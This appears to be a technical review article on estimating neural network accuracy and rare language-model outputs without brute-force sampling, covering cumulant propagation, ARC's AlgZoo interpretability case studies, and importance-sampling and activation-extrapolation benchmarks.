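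On the fully trained network, the true soft accuracy was 0.99990 and the estimate was 0.99992. Accuracy is easy to estimate when a network is almost always right, so Wu also made 100 copies with random noise added to every parameter. The estimates for these copies broadly followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Sampling noise can't explain this gap, since the standard error of 10,000 runs is at most half a percentage point.

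Part of the gap may come from the coarse bins. In tests on five damaged copies, using more bins always lowered the estimate. Wu says the estimator is "clearly doing something right". Wu did not use its results to choose between versions of it, so the agreement is less likely to be a product of tuning.

The result is less impressive compared with sampling, because running a network on a sample of 400 lists would be at least as accurate as the estimator was on the damaged copies. Soft accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the average over 400 lists has a standard error of at most 2.5 points. Wu did not compare the two methods at equal compute, but reports that each estimate took about three seconds.

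### Deduction and projection

Wu's later thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), describes such methods in general terms. A deduction-projection estimator alternates between deduction steps, which are exact calculations, and projection steps. A projection step replaces a complicated intermediate result, such as the joint distribution of all the activations in a layer, with a similar but simpler one. Without the projections, the final answer would be exact, but the intermediate results would usually become too complicated to handle.

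The designer of such an estimator must choose a family of simple distributions and a rule for finding the closest member. Covariance propagation uses the family of all Gaussians. Wu measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and the closest Gaussian is the one with the same means and covariances. According to Wu, cumulant propagation with K above 2 has no such interpretation. The max-of-k estimator roughly follows this design, with ten-bin distributions as its simple family.

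Wu tested the idea on recurrent neural networks, which read a list one number at a time. The network has d hidden neurons, which start at zero. After reading a number x, it updates their activations h by the rule

new h = ReLU(Wh + wx),

where the matrix W and the vector w are the same at every step. After the last of n numbers, it calculates n logits from h, and the highest logit is its answer. The task is to give the position of the second-largest number. For the list 0.2, 1.5, −0.5, 0.8, the correct answer is the fourth position. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and each one adds another round of ReLUs, so a longer list makes the network deeper.

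The calculation is linear within any region of inputs that activate the same neurons at each step. Each of the nd neuron activations is either on or off, so there are at most 2ⁿᵈ regions. The accuracy is the sum, over all regions, of the share of inputs that lie in that region and get the right answer.

For lists of three numbers, each region's share of the inputs can be calculated exactly. Each region is a cone with its tip at the origin, and it cuts a polygon out of a sphere of radius 1 centred there. By Girard's theorem, the area of a polygon with N sides on this sphere is the sum of its angles minus (N − 2)π. Dividing that area by 4π, the area of the sphere, gives the region's share. There is no general formula of this kind for longer lists, and the number of regions also grows exponentially with the length of the list.

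Wu's estimator for longer lists, Gaussian mixture half-space pruning (GMHP), approximates both parts of the calculation. It starts with a separate case for each possible pair of positions of the largest and second-largest entries, and represents each case by a probability and a Gaussian over the inputs. At every ReLU, it splits each case in two, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and fits a new Gaussian to each half. It then keeps only the most probable cases (10,000 in the main experiments).

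To illustrate the Gaussian step, let x₀ and x₁ be independent standard normal variables. The probability that x₀ is positive and x₁ is larger than x₀ is exactly 1/8, or 0.125. The method first conditions on x₀ being positive, which has probability 1/2 and leaves x₀ with mean 0.798 and variance 0.363. Treating x₀ as Gaussian with that mean and variance gives a probability of 0.247 that x₁ exceeds it, and multiplying by 1/2 gives an estimate of 0.124.

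But if x₁ must also be negative, the three conditions contradict each other and the true probability is zero. The method gives about 0.006, because a Gaussian assigns some probability to every value. Such contradictions are common. In a network with three inputs and three neurons, Wu found that 97.7 per cent of the possible regions were empty.

### Using an estimate of accuracy to train a network

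Wu tested GMHP mainly as a training objective. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that improve some score. Sampled accuracy cannot guide these steps, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the network's answer on a given input. The usual substitute is cross-entropy, which penalises the network for assigning a low probability to the correct answer. GMHP estimates accuracy itself and changes smoothly with the weights, so training can optimise it directly.

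The main experiment used 16 network sizes, with 3 to 6 neurons and lists of 4, 5, 6 or 8 numbers. The networks had between 24 and 90 parameters. For each size, Wu trained five networks with cross-entropy, kept the most accurate and trained it further on a different objective. In checks on two of the networks, more training with cross-entropy made almost no difference.

Two of the alternative losses use sampled inputs and depend on the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest other logit. Sigmoid separation loss replaces the yes-or-no score for a correct answer with a steep but smooth curve, so training concentrates on inputs where the network is close to changing its answer. Hook loss penalises any margin below a fixed size. The table shows the change in accuracy, measured by sampling, in percentage points relative to the cross-entropy networks.

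| Objective | Networks improved (of 16) | Average change | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMHP | 11 | +0.5 | +3.3 | −3.1 |
| Sigmoid separation loss | 14 | +1.6 | +4.1 | −1.9 |
| Hook loss | 4 | −2.0 | +1.9 | −6.7 |

Wu calls this the first compelling example of deductive estimators outperforming traditional machine learning. The claim is fair for cross-entropy, but sigmoid separation loss, which relies on ordinary sampling, did better than GMHP on 13 of the 16 networks. GMHP did better only on three of the four networks with three neurons. The amount of training also differed, since GMHP ran for 250 steps and the sampled objectives ran for 500 steps with about a million inputs each.

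The experiment provides little evidence about whether GMHP's estimates are accurate. On a network with three neurons and four inputs, training on GMHP raised the true accuracy more than training on either sampled objective did, but GMHP consistently underestimated that accuracy by many percentage points. Training needs only the direction in which accuracy improves, and an estimator can get this right even when its estimates of the accuracy itself are far off. Wu suggests a later test that compares such an estimator with sampling at the same compute.

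Even a perfect estimate can be a poor training objective. For a network with two neurons and three inputs, training directly on the exact accuracy raised it only from 42.52 to 42.58 per cent. The network often gave equal logits, and Wu had counted these ties as partly correct. When Wu counted them as wrong and trained on that stricter measure, accuracy reached 46.2 per cent by either definition. The first run had evidently got stuck, so if training on an estimate fails to improve a network, that is not good evidence that the estimate was wrong.

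### A network with ten parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* collection contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, divided into four families by task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family trained to find the second-largest number, whose networks have the same design as those in Wu's thesis. A network with d neurons that reads n numbers has d + d² + nd parameters. That gives 10 parameters for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for 16 neurons and ten numbers.

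With two numbers, the second largest is simply the smaller one. ARC gives a set of weights that solves this task perfectly. Call the neurons A and B. After the first number x₀, their activations are ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second number x₁, they are

A = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B = ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

The first logit is A − B and the second is B − A. If the list is 3, 1, then A is 0 and B is 2. The logits are then −2 and 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position.

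The trained network works in nearly the same way. ARC first rescaled its neurons so that the weights on the input became exactly 1 and −1, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The weights between the neurons then have the same signs as in the perfect version but different sizes, and both neurons can be active at the end. The network can therefore finish with only A active, only B active or both. Each can happen with a positive or a negative first number, which gives six wedge-shaped regions in the plane of inputs.

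In every wedge, the second logit minus the first is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. The network is right when this difference has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. In the four wedges with one active neuron, ARC only has to check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger to show that the network is always right.

The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. The network changes its answer along the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁ instead, so it gets the inputs between the two lines wrong. ARC found that a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. If they differ by a small fraction ε, the lines are ε/2 radians apart. This happens on both sides of the origin, so the errors take up ε of the 2π radians in a full circle:

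error rate ≈ (1/2,048)/(2π) ≈ 1/13,000.

The estimate is very close to the error rate that ARC reports measuring by running the network. It takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need about 1.3 million runs to measure the error rate to within 10 per cent.

ARC also scored the explanation by surprise accounting, which counts the coincidences an explanation relies on. Checking the signs of all ten parameters and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ adds 4 bits in total for the first four wedges and 11 bits for each of the other two, where they are nearly equal, which brings the total to about 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about as much optimisation, since it probably had to bring the coefficients close together. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

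### Why checking every region stops working

ARC describes this analysis as "pretty 'brute force'" because it goes through the linear regions one by one. The number of regions can grow very large with longer lists. The upper limit on their number, 2^(nd), is 16 for the ten-parameter network, which has only six regions. It is 4,096 for the 32-parameter network and about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ for the 432-parameter network. Many of these regions must be empty, but even a minute fraction of 10⁴⁸ is too many to check. By comparison, a sampler needs only a few thousand operations per run.

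Under surprise accounting, the limit on the number of regions an explanation can check is even lower. The optimisation that selected a network cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store its weights, so a full understanding must not use more bits than that. At 32 bits per parameter, the 432-parameter network takes 13,824 bits to store. If checking each region uses at least one bit, an explanation of this network can check at most 13,824 regions. For the 32-parameter network, the limit is 1,024 regions.

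Ignoring small regions helps if a few large ones contain most of the inputs. In Wu's exact calculation for a network with three neurons and lists of three numbers, the ten largest regions accounted for almost all of the network's accuracy. But Wu measured region sizes only for lists of that length, where the exact formula works.

### Symmetries in a network with 32 parameters

The 32-parameter network finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. ARC's analysis again works with linear regions, but uses approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of separate checks. When one part of the network nearly mirrors another, a single calculation can cover both.

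ARC made two estimates of the accuracy, which use different symmetries and different amounts of compute. It scored them on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, and found that they roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

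This is the largest network in the collection for which ARC claims such a result. Matching sampling here is a much weaker result than the thousandfold advantage that Wu and colleagues found in random networks with two hidden layers. It also required studying one network in detail, while cumulant propagation works on any set of random weights.

### Features in a network with 432 parameters

The 432-parameter network finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. It has too many regions to check, so ARC looked for neurons that compute something recognisable.

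Two of the 16 neurons, numbers 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. Their activations depend almost entirely on each other and the input x. At each step they follow approximately

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4),

new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

Suppose that the list starts with 2, 5, 3. After the 2, the neurons are at 0 and 2. After the 5, they are at 2 and 3, because 5 exceeds the previous maximum by 3. After the 3, they are at 5 and 0. Neuron 2 therefore holds the maximum up to the previous number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. (If every number so far is negative, both are zero.)

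Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls below the maximum so far. Neurons 6 and 1 make a similar comparison but leave one earlier number out of the maximum. Such leave-one-out maximums are useful for this task. In the list 2, 5, 3, leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum to 3, the second-largest number, while leaving out either other number has no effect. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums, and it was 99 per cent accurate.

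The hand-built network shows that the method works, but it doesn't explain the trained network. It has 22 neurons where the trained network has 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to counterparts in it. The descriptions of the first five trained neurons are only approximate, and ARC did not work out how the errors in them build up. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, with no small group that can be studied separately.

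ARC treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of its loss (the score that training minimises) or, in these case studies, its accuracy. Statements such as "neuron 2 holds the maximum" are useful steps towards an estimate, but they are not enough to work out how often the network fails. Someone who knew all the features above still could not derive an accuracy of 95.3 per cent rather than 90 or 99. The hand-built network's 99 per cent cannot serve as the estimate, because that network has different weights.

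A crude estimate made before any analysis would be 10 per cent, because the network has ten possible answers, and this estimate would have a squared error of about 0.73. Running the network once on a random input and estimating 0 or 100 per cent from the result has an expected squared error of only 0.045, and averaging more runs divides this error by the number of runs. A thousand runs give a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. At roughly 6,000 FLOPs per run, they take about six million FLOPs, which is trivial for any modern computer.

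### An open challenge

ARC asks readers to design a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network at equal compute. It suggests averaging the error over noisy copies of the network, and says a good method should also work on the five versions trained from other random seeds. ARC would consider success on most of the collection's larger networks a major research breakthrough. It expects a solution to combine, mostly automatically, features like those above with the symmetry-based counting from the smaller networks.

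At least two readers attempted the challenge in comments on ARC's post. One found that a linear formula closely approximates the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula uses the largest and second largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The reader acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

Martin Keane set every input except the two largest to zero and found that the network's accuracy rose to 100 per cent, which made its behaviour much easier to study. He then worked out which neurons stay active after each of the two numbers arrives. With that pattern fixed, each ReLU acts linearly, so the remaining steps combine into a single matrix. The final state can then be calculated from the two numbers, their order and their positions.

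A commenter asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, and pointed out that the correlations would have to come from the weights instead of observation. Keane replied with code that calculates the final state, but was unsure whether it did what was asked. The code starts from known patterns of active neurons and describes what the network does with two numbers. It doesn't give an accuracy over random lists of ten, which the challenge requires.

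Keane's simplification also removes the cause of the network's errors. If the network is always right when the other eight numbers are zero, then its 4.7 per cent error rate must come from interference by those numbers. An estimate that ignored them would put accuracy at 100 per cent, which is 4.7 percentage points too high, and an estimate from about 20 sampled runs would typically be off by about as much. An accurate estimate requires predicting how often the smaller numbers change the answer, which is harder than explaining how the network gets it right.

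There is no known published solution, and ARC's post still described the challenge as open in late August 2026. In May, Wu and colleagues reported progress on wide random networks. They only conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match sampling on trained networks, provided that the estimator also receives information about how training produced the weights.

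## Small language models and rare next tokens

Language models are far too large for the analysis ARC applied to its tiny trained networks. In the smallest model that Wu and Hilton tested, the last matrix alone has about 25 million weights. Their estimators therefore all run the model on a sample of inputs, and are designed to get more information from those runs than a count of how often the rare token comes up.

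In October 2024, Wu and Hilton published what appears to be the first test of this kind on trained language models, and they presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, with activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and estimates the probability from its tail. Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both methods did better than plain sampling. Later researchers have questioned how much this ranking depends on the scoring.

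### The task

A language model reads a string of tokens and assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary. Wu and Hilton took the token with the highest logit as the output, so a given input always produces the same output and only the input is random. For a chosen target token, they estimated the share of inputs on which that token has the highest logit.

The models are transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. Wu and Hilton specified eight input distributions, with inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. Each distribution draws the token at every position independently. One produces hexadecimal strings, and another produces English words at their usual frequencies but in random order. The most structured follows the pattern "A for American R for Return", with random words that start with the right letters, and ends with a random letter followed by "for".

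For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens at random from those whose probability in the ground-truth sample of 2³² inputs was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. (With hexadecimal strings, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so the test used them all.)

The budget of about 65,536 runs was set so that plain sampling would nearly always return zero. This holds for most of the probability range. When the probability is 10⁻⁶, a sample of this size has about a 6 per cent chance of containing a hit, but at 10⁻⁵ the chance rises to about 48 per cent.

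The benchmark represents plain sampling by the best constant, a single number used as the estimate for every target. Wu and Hilton's calibration before scoring turns a method that always returns zero into such a constant. Real samples would probably do slightly better, because their occasional hits would mostly be on the more likely targets.

### Searching for inputs that produce the target

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q under which the target is more common than under the original distribution p. Each input x that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, so the average is still an unbiased estimate of the target's probability under p.

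For example, suppose a model outputs the target only when two particular tokens appear at two particular positions, each with probability 1/1,000. The target's probability is then one in a million. If q raises both token probabilities to 1/10, one input in a hundred produces the target, and each hit counts as (0.001/0.1)², or 0.0001. The average is 0.01 × 0.0001, which is the correct one in a million. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain about 655 hits and measure the probability to within about 4 per cent, but it is hard to know which tokens to make more likely.

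Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) finds them from the model's gradients, which approximate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit. It works in 256 batches of 256 inputs:

1. Draw a batch from the current q, which is the original distribution at the start.
2. Calculate the gradient for every input and average over the batch, which gives each token at each position a score.
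3. Combine the scores with those from earlier batches, giving recent batches more weight.
4. Set the new probability of each token in proportion to its original probability times exp(score/T).

Lowering the temperature T moves q further from the original distribution. Each batch also produces an importance sampling estimate, and the final estimate is the average of all 256.

ITGIS still draws each token independently, so it can't represent combinations of tokens. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, making any one token more likely at both positions captures only a small part of the pattern.

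Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead scores whole inputs. It sets q(x) in proportion to p(x) exp(target logit/T), which favours any combination of tokens that raises the logit. Nobody can sample from q directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient there to propose a new token, and accepts the change with a probability chosen so that the walk eventually visits inputs in proportion to q(x). Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks, each with 1,024 warm-up steps followed by 2,048 recorded steps.

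MHIS also needs the constant that makes the probabilities in q add up to 1, and it estimates this constant from the same walk. Wu and Hilton say most of the error comes from other steps.

Wu and Hilton tuned T separately for each method, model and input distribution, using 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. These tokens are more common than the test targets, and they expect that tuning on more tokens, and rarer ones, would give moderately better results.

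### Extrapolating from activations

Both importance sampling methods return zero if they never find an input that produces the target. Activation extrapolation needs no such input.

The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records the target's logit minus the highest logit on each of 65,536 random inputs. This difference is zero when the target is the top token and negative otherwise. Like the Gaussian extrapolation for random networks, GLD uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ to estimate how often the difference reaches zero. In practice, Wu and Hilton used the formula

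exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

with a, b, c and ε fitted to targets whose probabilities were known.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses values from one step earlier in the model, the 512 activations that the last matrix converts into logits. It records these activations on 65,536 random inputs and whitens them, which means converting them to uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. It then looks for the smallest departure from the average activation that would make the target the top token. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely way for the target to appear.

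QLD splits each recorded activation into a part along that departure and a remainder. It then combines each run's part with every run's remainder, as if the two were independent. This gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial activations, as many as there are inputs in the ground-truth sample. The estimate is the share of these artificial activations that make the target the top token.

For each remainder, the parts that produce the target lie in a single interval. Once the program has sorted the parts by size, it can quickly count those in the interval without checking the pairs one by one.

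Pairing saves runs only if both pieces influence the output. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent Gaussian quantities and a target that appears when their weighted sum is large enough. If the target's probability is 10⁻⁸ and the quantities have equal weight, QLD needs roughly 10,000 runs to detect it. QLD needs about 28,000 runs if one quantity has twice the weight of the other, and about 100 million, the same as plain sampling, if only one quantity matters.

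QLD and GLD both rely on samples. QLD uses the weights of the last matrix exactly, but its information about everything before that matrix comes from running the model. GLD does not analyse any weights. Cumulant propagation, by contrast, calculates its statistics from the weights of every layer. Wu and Hilton describe QLD as an early proof of concept for deductive estimates based on a presumption of independence.

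GLD and QLD have one practical advantage over importance sampling because they need only examples of inputs, while importance sampling requires the probability of each input under the original distribution. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, both could be applied in their current form to inputs whose tokens are not independent.

### Results by model size

The table shows the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight input distributions, after calibration. Lower is better.

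| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On average, both importance sampling methods beat QLD at every size, and QLD beat GLD. GLD was only slightly better than the constant.

Even the best method was not very accurate. A single estimate would have a loss of 1.48 if it were about 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error of log probability, with a separate calibration. On the four-layer model, the typical error by that measure was about a factor of 5 for MHIS, 7 for ITGIS, 9 for QLD, 12 for GLD and 14 for the constant.

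The losses of ITGIS and QLD rose as models grew from one layer to four, but the loss of MHIS did not. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens and are harder to approximate by adding up the effects of separate tokens.

### Results by input distribution

The averages hide large differences between types of input. These are the losses for the four-layer model:

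| Inputs | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal strings | 2.48 | 2.29 | 2.43 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| Capitalised words from Python code | 2.49 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| Python tokens ending in a colon | 2.93 | 2.73 | 2.44 | 2.13 | 1.17 |
| Python tokens starting with "if" | 2.65 | 2.54 | 1.83 | 1.84 | 0.93 |
| "He screamed" or "She screamed", then capitals | 2.60 | 2.54 | 2.41 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
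| English words | 2.70 | 2.74 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Spanish text | 2.64 | 2.50 | 1.77 | 1.66 | 2.19 |
| Letters matched with words | 2.50 | 2.19 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 0.55 |

The last row has the largest gap between the two importance sampling methods. With one layer, ITGIS did better on these inputs, with a loss of 0.80 against 1.23 for MHIS. With four layers, ITGIS was little better than the constant, while MHIS had its lowest loss in the benchmark. A likely reason is that the four-layer model looks up the word that followed the same letter earlier in the input, so its output depends on a combination of tokens, which ITGIS can't represent.

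All the methods did poorly on hexadecimal strings. The best temperature for ITGIS in tuning was 5, the highest value tried, which keeps q close to the original distribution. The gradients were evidently little help in finding the target.

Across all three models, QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, the one-layer model on Spanish text. It beat one of the two importance sampling methods in several others.

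Importance sampling's lead might have been larger with better methods than the ones Wu and Hilton used, ITGIS and MHIS. ARC says that more advanced methods, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, may have outperformed both. ARC did not implement the more advanced methods because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

### Where the independence assumption fails

QLD assumes that the part of an activation along the chosen direction is independent of the rest. Whitening guarantees only that the two are uncorrelated, which is a much weaker condition.

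Suppose the target needs both pieces to be strongly positive, and each is strongly positive on one input in 1,000 and strongly negative equally often. QLD pairs them as if they were independent, so it would estimate a probability of one in a million. If the two were large in magnitude on exactly the same inputs, with unrelated signs, they would be uncorrelated, but both would be strongly positive on one input in 2,000, and the estimate would be 500 times too low. If they were never large on the same input, they would also be uncorrelated, but the true probability would be zero.

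Wu and Hilton found evidence that this assumption limits QLD in practice. When they gave QLD many more than 65,536 runs, its estimates improved but levelled off while still worse than those from importance sampling. More runs would have removed the problem if its only cause had been too few runs or an uneven split of influence between the two pieces.

GLD avoids splitting the activations but assumes a Gaussian shape. In the threshold experiment on random networks, the same assumption made estimates worse as outputs became rarer, even though those networks were nearly Gaussian. There is less reason to expect that shape in a trained model.

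Wu and Hilton still prefer the general idea of extrapolation, because finding an input that produces a given output can be practically impossible even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the code as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The example shows that importance sampling can fail completely, but not how often trained language models behave like this.

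### Scoring the raw estimates

Calibration favours methods that often return zero, and it relies on known probabilities that a user would not normally have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeats the benchmark without calibration, using the same models, input distributions and ground-truth probabilities.

The raw estimates from ITGIS and MHIS were often zero for the rarest targets. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu attribute the overestimates to the independence assumption, because a language model's activations contain extreme values that can remain dependent after whitening.

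They also introduced another extrapolation method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It records activations near the end of the model, whitens them and fits a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. It then reaches the rare output in stages:

1. Draw a population of activations from the fitted distribution and score each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
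2. Set a threshold, discard the activations below it and replace them with copies of the rest.
3. Move the activations at random, in a way that follows the fitted distribution but never takes them below the threshold.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until the score reaches zero, where the target becomes the top token.

The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each stage. If a tenth survive each stage, seven stages reach a probability of 10⁻⁷. The moves use only the last step of the model, so the search does not require rerunning the whole model.

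The ranking of the methods depended on the penalty for underestimates. Parulekar and Liu devised a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With a much heavier penalty for underestimates, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because QLD's estimates were usually too high.

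The tie on the two-layer model means that uncalibrated QLD did better there than either importance sampling method, which reverses Wu and Hilton's ranking. Raw scores show whether a method's estimate can be used without adjustment. An estimate of zero can't be used that way, though a user who knew that it meant "no input found" would treat it with caution.

GA-AMLS still has the independence problem, because its fitted distribution treats the whitened coordinates as independent. Its errors also vary more from token to token than QLD's. On hexadecimal strings, some estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute mainly to the wrong tail shape. The search may also reach activations that no input can produce. Noise in the sampled ground truth is too small to explain these differences, though it affects scores for the rarest tokens.

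### Rare stories from a TinyStories model

A rare output may also be a whole passage of text, and the randomness may come from the model instead of the input. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, using TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They gave it a fixed opening about a rhinoceros in a forest and let it continue for 100 tokens, sampling each token from the model's probabilities.

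They measured two properties of the text. One was the log of the probability the model gave to the continuation. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age a text requires:

4.71 × characters per word + 0.5 × words per sentence − 21.43.

The model was trained to write for small children, so a high index is a harmless stand-in for unwanted behaviour. Dorman and colleagues capped the index at 15.

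Transition path sampling, a method from physics, was used to explore the tails of the index's distribution. It cuts a continuation at a random point and lets the model rewrite everything after the cut. If the new text's index is further in the favoured direction, the method keeps the new text. If not, it keeps the new text only with probability exp(−λ × change in index), where λ sets the strength and direction of the bias. With λ = −0.1, which favours high values, the method accepts a fall of 10 points about 37 per cent of the time.

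Dorman and colleagues increased the bias in ten steps towards each tail and generated about 8 million continuations. They discarded the first tenth of each run and any bias level at which parallel runs disagreed too much. They combined the rest with 200,000 ordinary samples, using a standard technique that weights each continuation to undo the bias. Like importance sampling, this recovers probabilities under the original model.

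The comparison used 4.2 million continuations generated by direct sampling, which took about as many tokens as the biased method. The biased method estimated densities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could measure, and its confidence intervals were narrower in the tails.

However, this is a weaker check than Wu and Hilton's. Their ground-truth sample was 65,536 times larger than each method's budget, so it covered the rare outputs they were testing. A direct sample of 4.2 million is too small to confirm probabilities far below one in 4.2 million, which the biased method is meant to estimate.

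In that range, Dorman and colleagues relied on internal checks. They recalculated the estimates from random selections of the independent runs to obtain 96 per cent confidence intervals. They confirmed that neighbouring bias levels produced texts as similar as the weighting requires. They also compared the full results with those from the first half of each run. Some tail estimates changed by nearly as much as their own value, so Dorman and colleagues say only that these are likely to be of the right order of magnitude.

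The study also collects the rare texts themselves, which a probability alone does not provide. Many continuations with a very high index repeated the same token dozens of times, as in a character called "Trurururu". The model gave some of these texts a high probability, although nothing similar would appear in a children's story. Dorman and colleagues suggest that a simple limit on repeated tokens could block such texts.

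The method works less well for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a text is unsafe, because the bias requires a quantity that changes gradually. A researcher would have to find a substitute, such as a count of suspicious words. The method also relies entirely on sampling and does not deduce a probability from the model's weights or activations.

### Using activations to guide sampling

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Zixuan Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method for estimating the chance that a model gives a certain kind of response to a fixed prompt. The method writes many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished texts into groups, which guide further sampling. The groups can be based on the model's activations, which may indicate how a response will end.

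It then gives each group a similar number of places and adjusts the weights to compensate. For example, with 100 unfinished texts in five groups, a group containing a single text of weight 0.01 would receive 20 places, each with a weight of 0.0005. The model continues all 20 copies separately, which samples more continuations of a promising but unusual opening without giving it more total weight. The estimate is the combined weight of the finished responses that show the behaviour.

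Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped, so if the activations are a poor guide, the estimate only becomes noisier. By contrast, a false independence assumption biases QLD's estimate however many runs are used.

The ideal guide would be the probability that the behaviour will occur, given the text so far. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that before the first token, this is the same probability the researcher is trying to estimate.

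## Whether the results carry over to large trained models

Cumulant propagation beats sampling on wide random networks because random weights keep the activations close to Gaussian. This may not hold after training, which adjusts all the weights together and may make the network's behaviour depend on statistics that the estimator leaves out. Large models also reuse weights and take inputs that no formula describes. ARC still expects such estimators to work on trained networks if they are given suitable information about the weights.

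### What training can do to the cumulants

A neuron in a wide network adds up many activations. By the central limit theorem, the total is nearly Gaussian if the activations are close to independent and no small group of them dominates. Wu and colleagues prove that higher-order cumulants shrink as a random network gets wider, but only on average over random weights, so the proof does not cover weights selected for a purpose.

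Training can make a neuron's input much more skewed by selecting the signs of the weights, even if their sizes stay the same. Suppose a neuron adds up 256 independent inputs, each with variance 1 and third cumulant 1, using weights of 1/16 or −1/16. The total has variance 1 whatever the signs are. With random signs, the third cumulants mostly cancel, and the skewness is typically about 1/256. If training makes every sign positive, the skewness is 1/16, which is 16 times larger. Correcting for skewness then raises the Gaussian estimate of the probability that the total is more than four standard deviations above its mean by about 66 per cent. With random signs, the correction typically changes that estimate by about 4 per cent.

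An estimator with K = 3 would detect this skew, but training can also create relations that appear only at a much higher order. For example, a network might be trained to output the product of nine independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Any nine of the ten numbers (the inputs and the output) are independent, so the relation between all ten does not appear in any cumulant below the tenth order. An estimator that stops at K = 4 would put the probability that all ten equal +1 at 1 in 1,024, but the true probability is 1 in 512. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10²⁴ tenth-order cumulants, which is too many to track.

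The method for estimating covariances also relies on the network being random. Keeping only the first term of the covariance series works well when two neurons are weakly correlated. At a correlation of 1/16, which is typical of a random network of width 256, the first term is about 2 per cent too low for ReLU inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. If training produces two neurons with a correlation of 0.9, the first term is 24 per cent too low.

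Wu and colleagues suggest dividing trained weights into a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random remainder. The estimator would handle the structured part separately and treat the remainder much as it treats random weights now. They leave the details to future work.

### Shared weights and inputs without a formula

The error of cumulant propagation grows with the number of layers, even before training. Language models add another difficulty because they use the same weights for every token they generate, which weakens the cancellation that random signs provide. The product of two independent random weights with mean 0 and variance 1 averages 0, but a signal that passes through the same weight twice is multiplied by the weight's square, which averages 1.

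ARC expects random recurrent networks, which share weights between steps, to be much harder than random MLPs. Recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, so even random ones are more likely to contain interesting structure. ARC thinks a method for them could be major progress towards a method for all networks.

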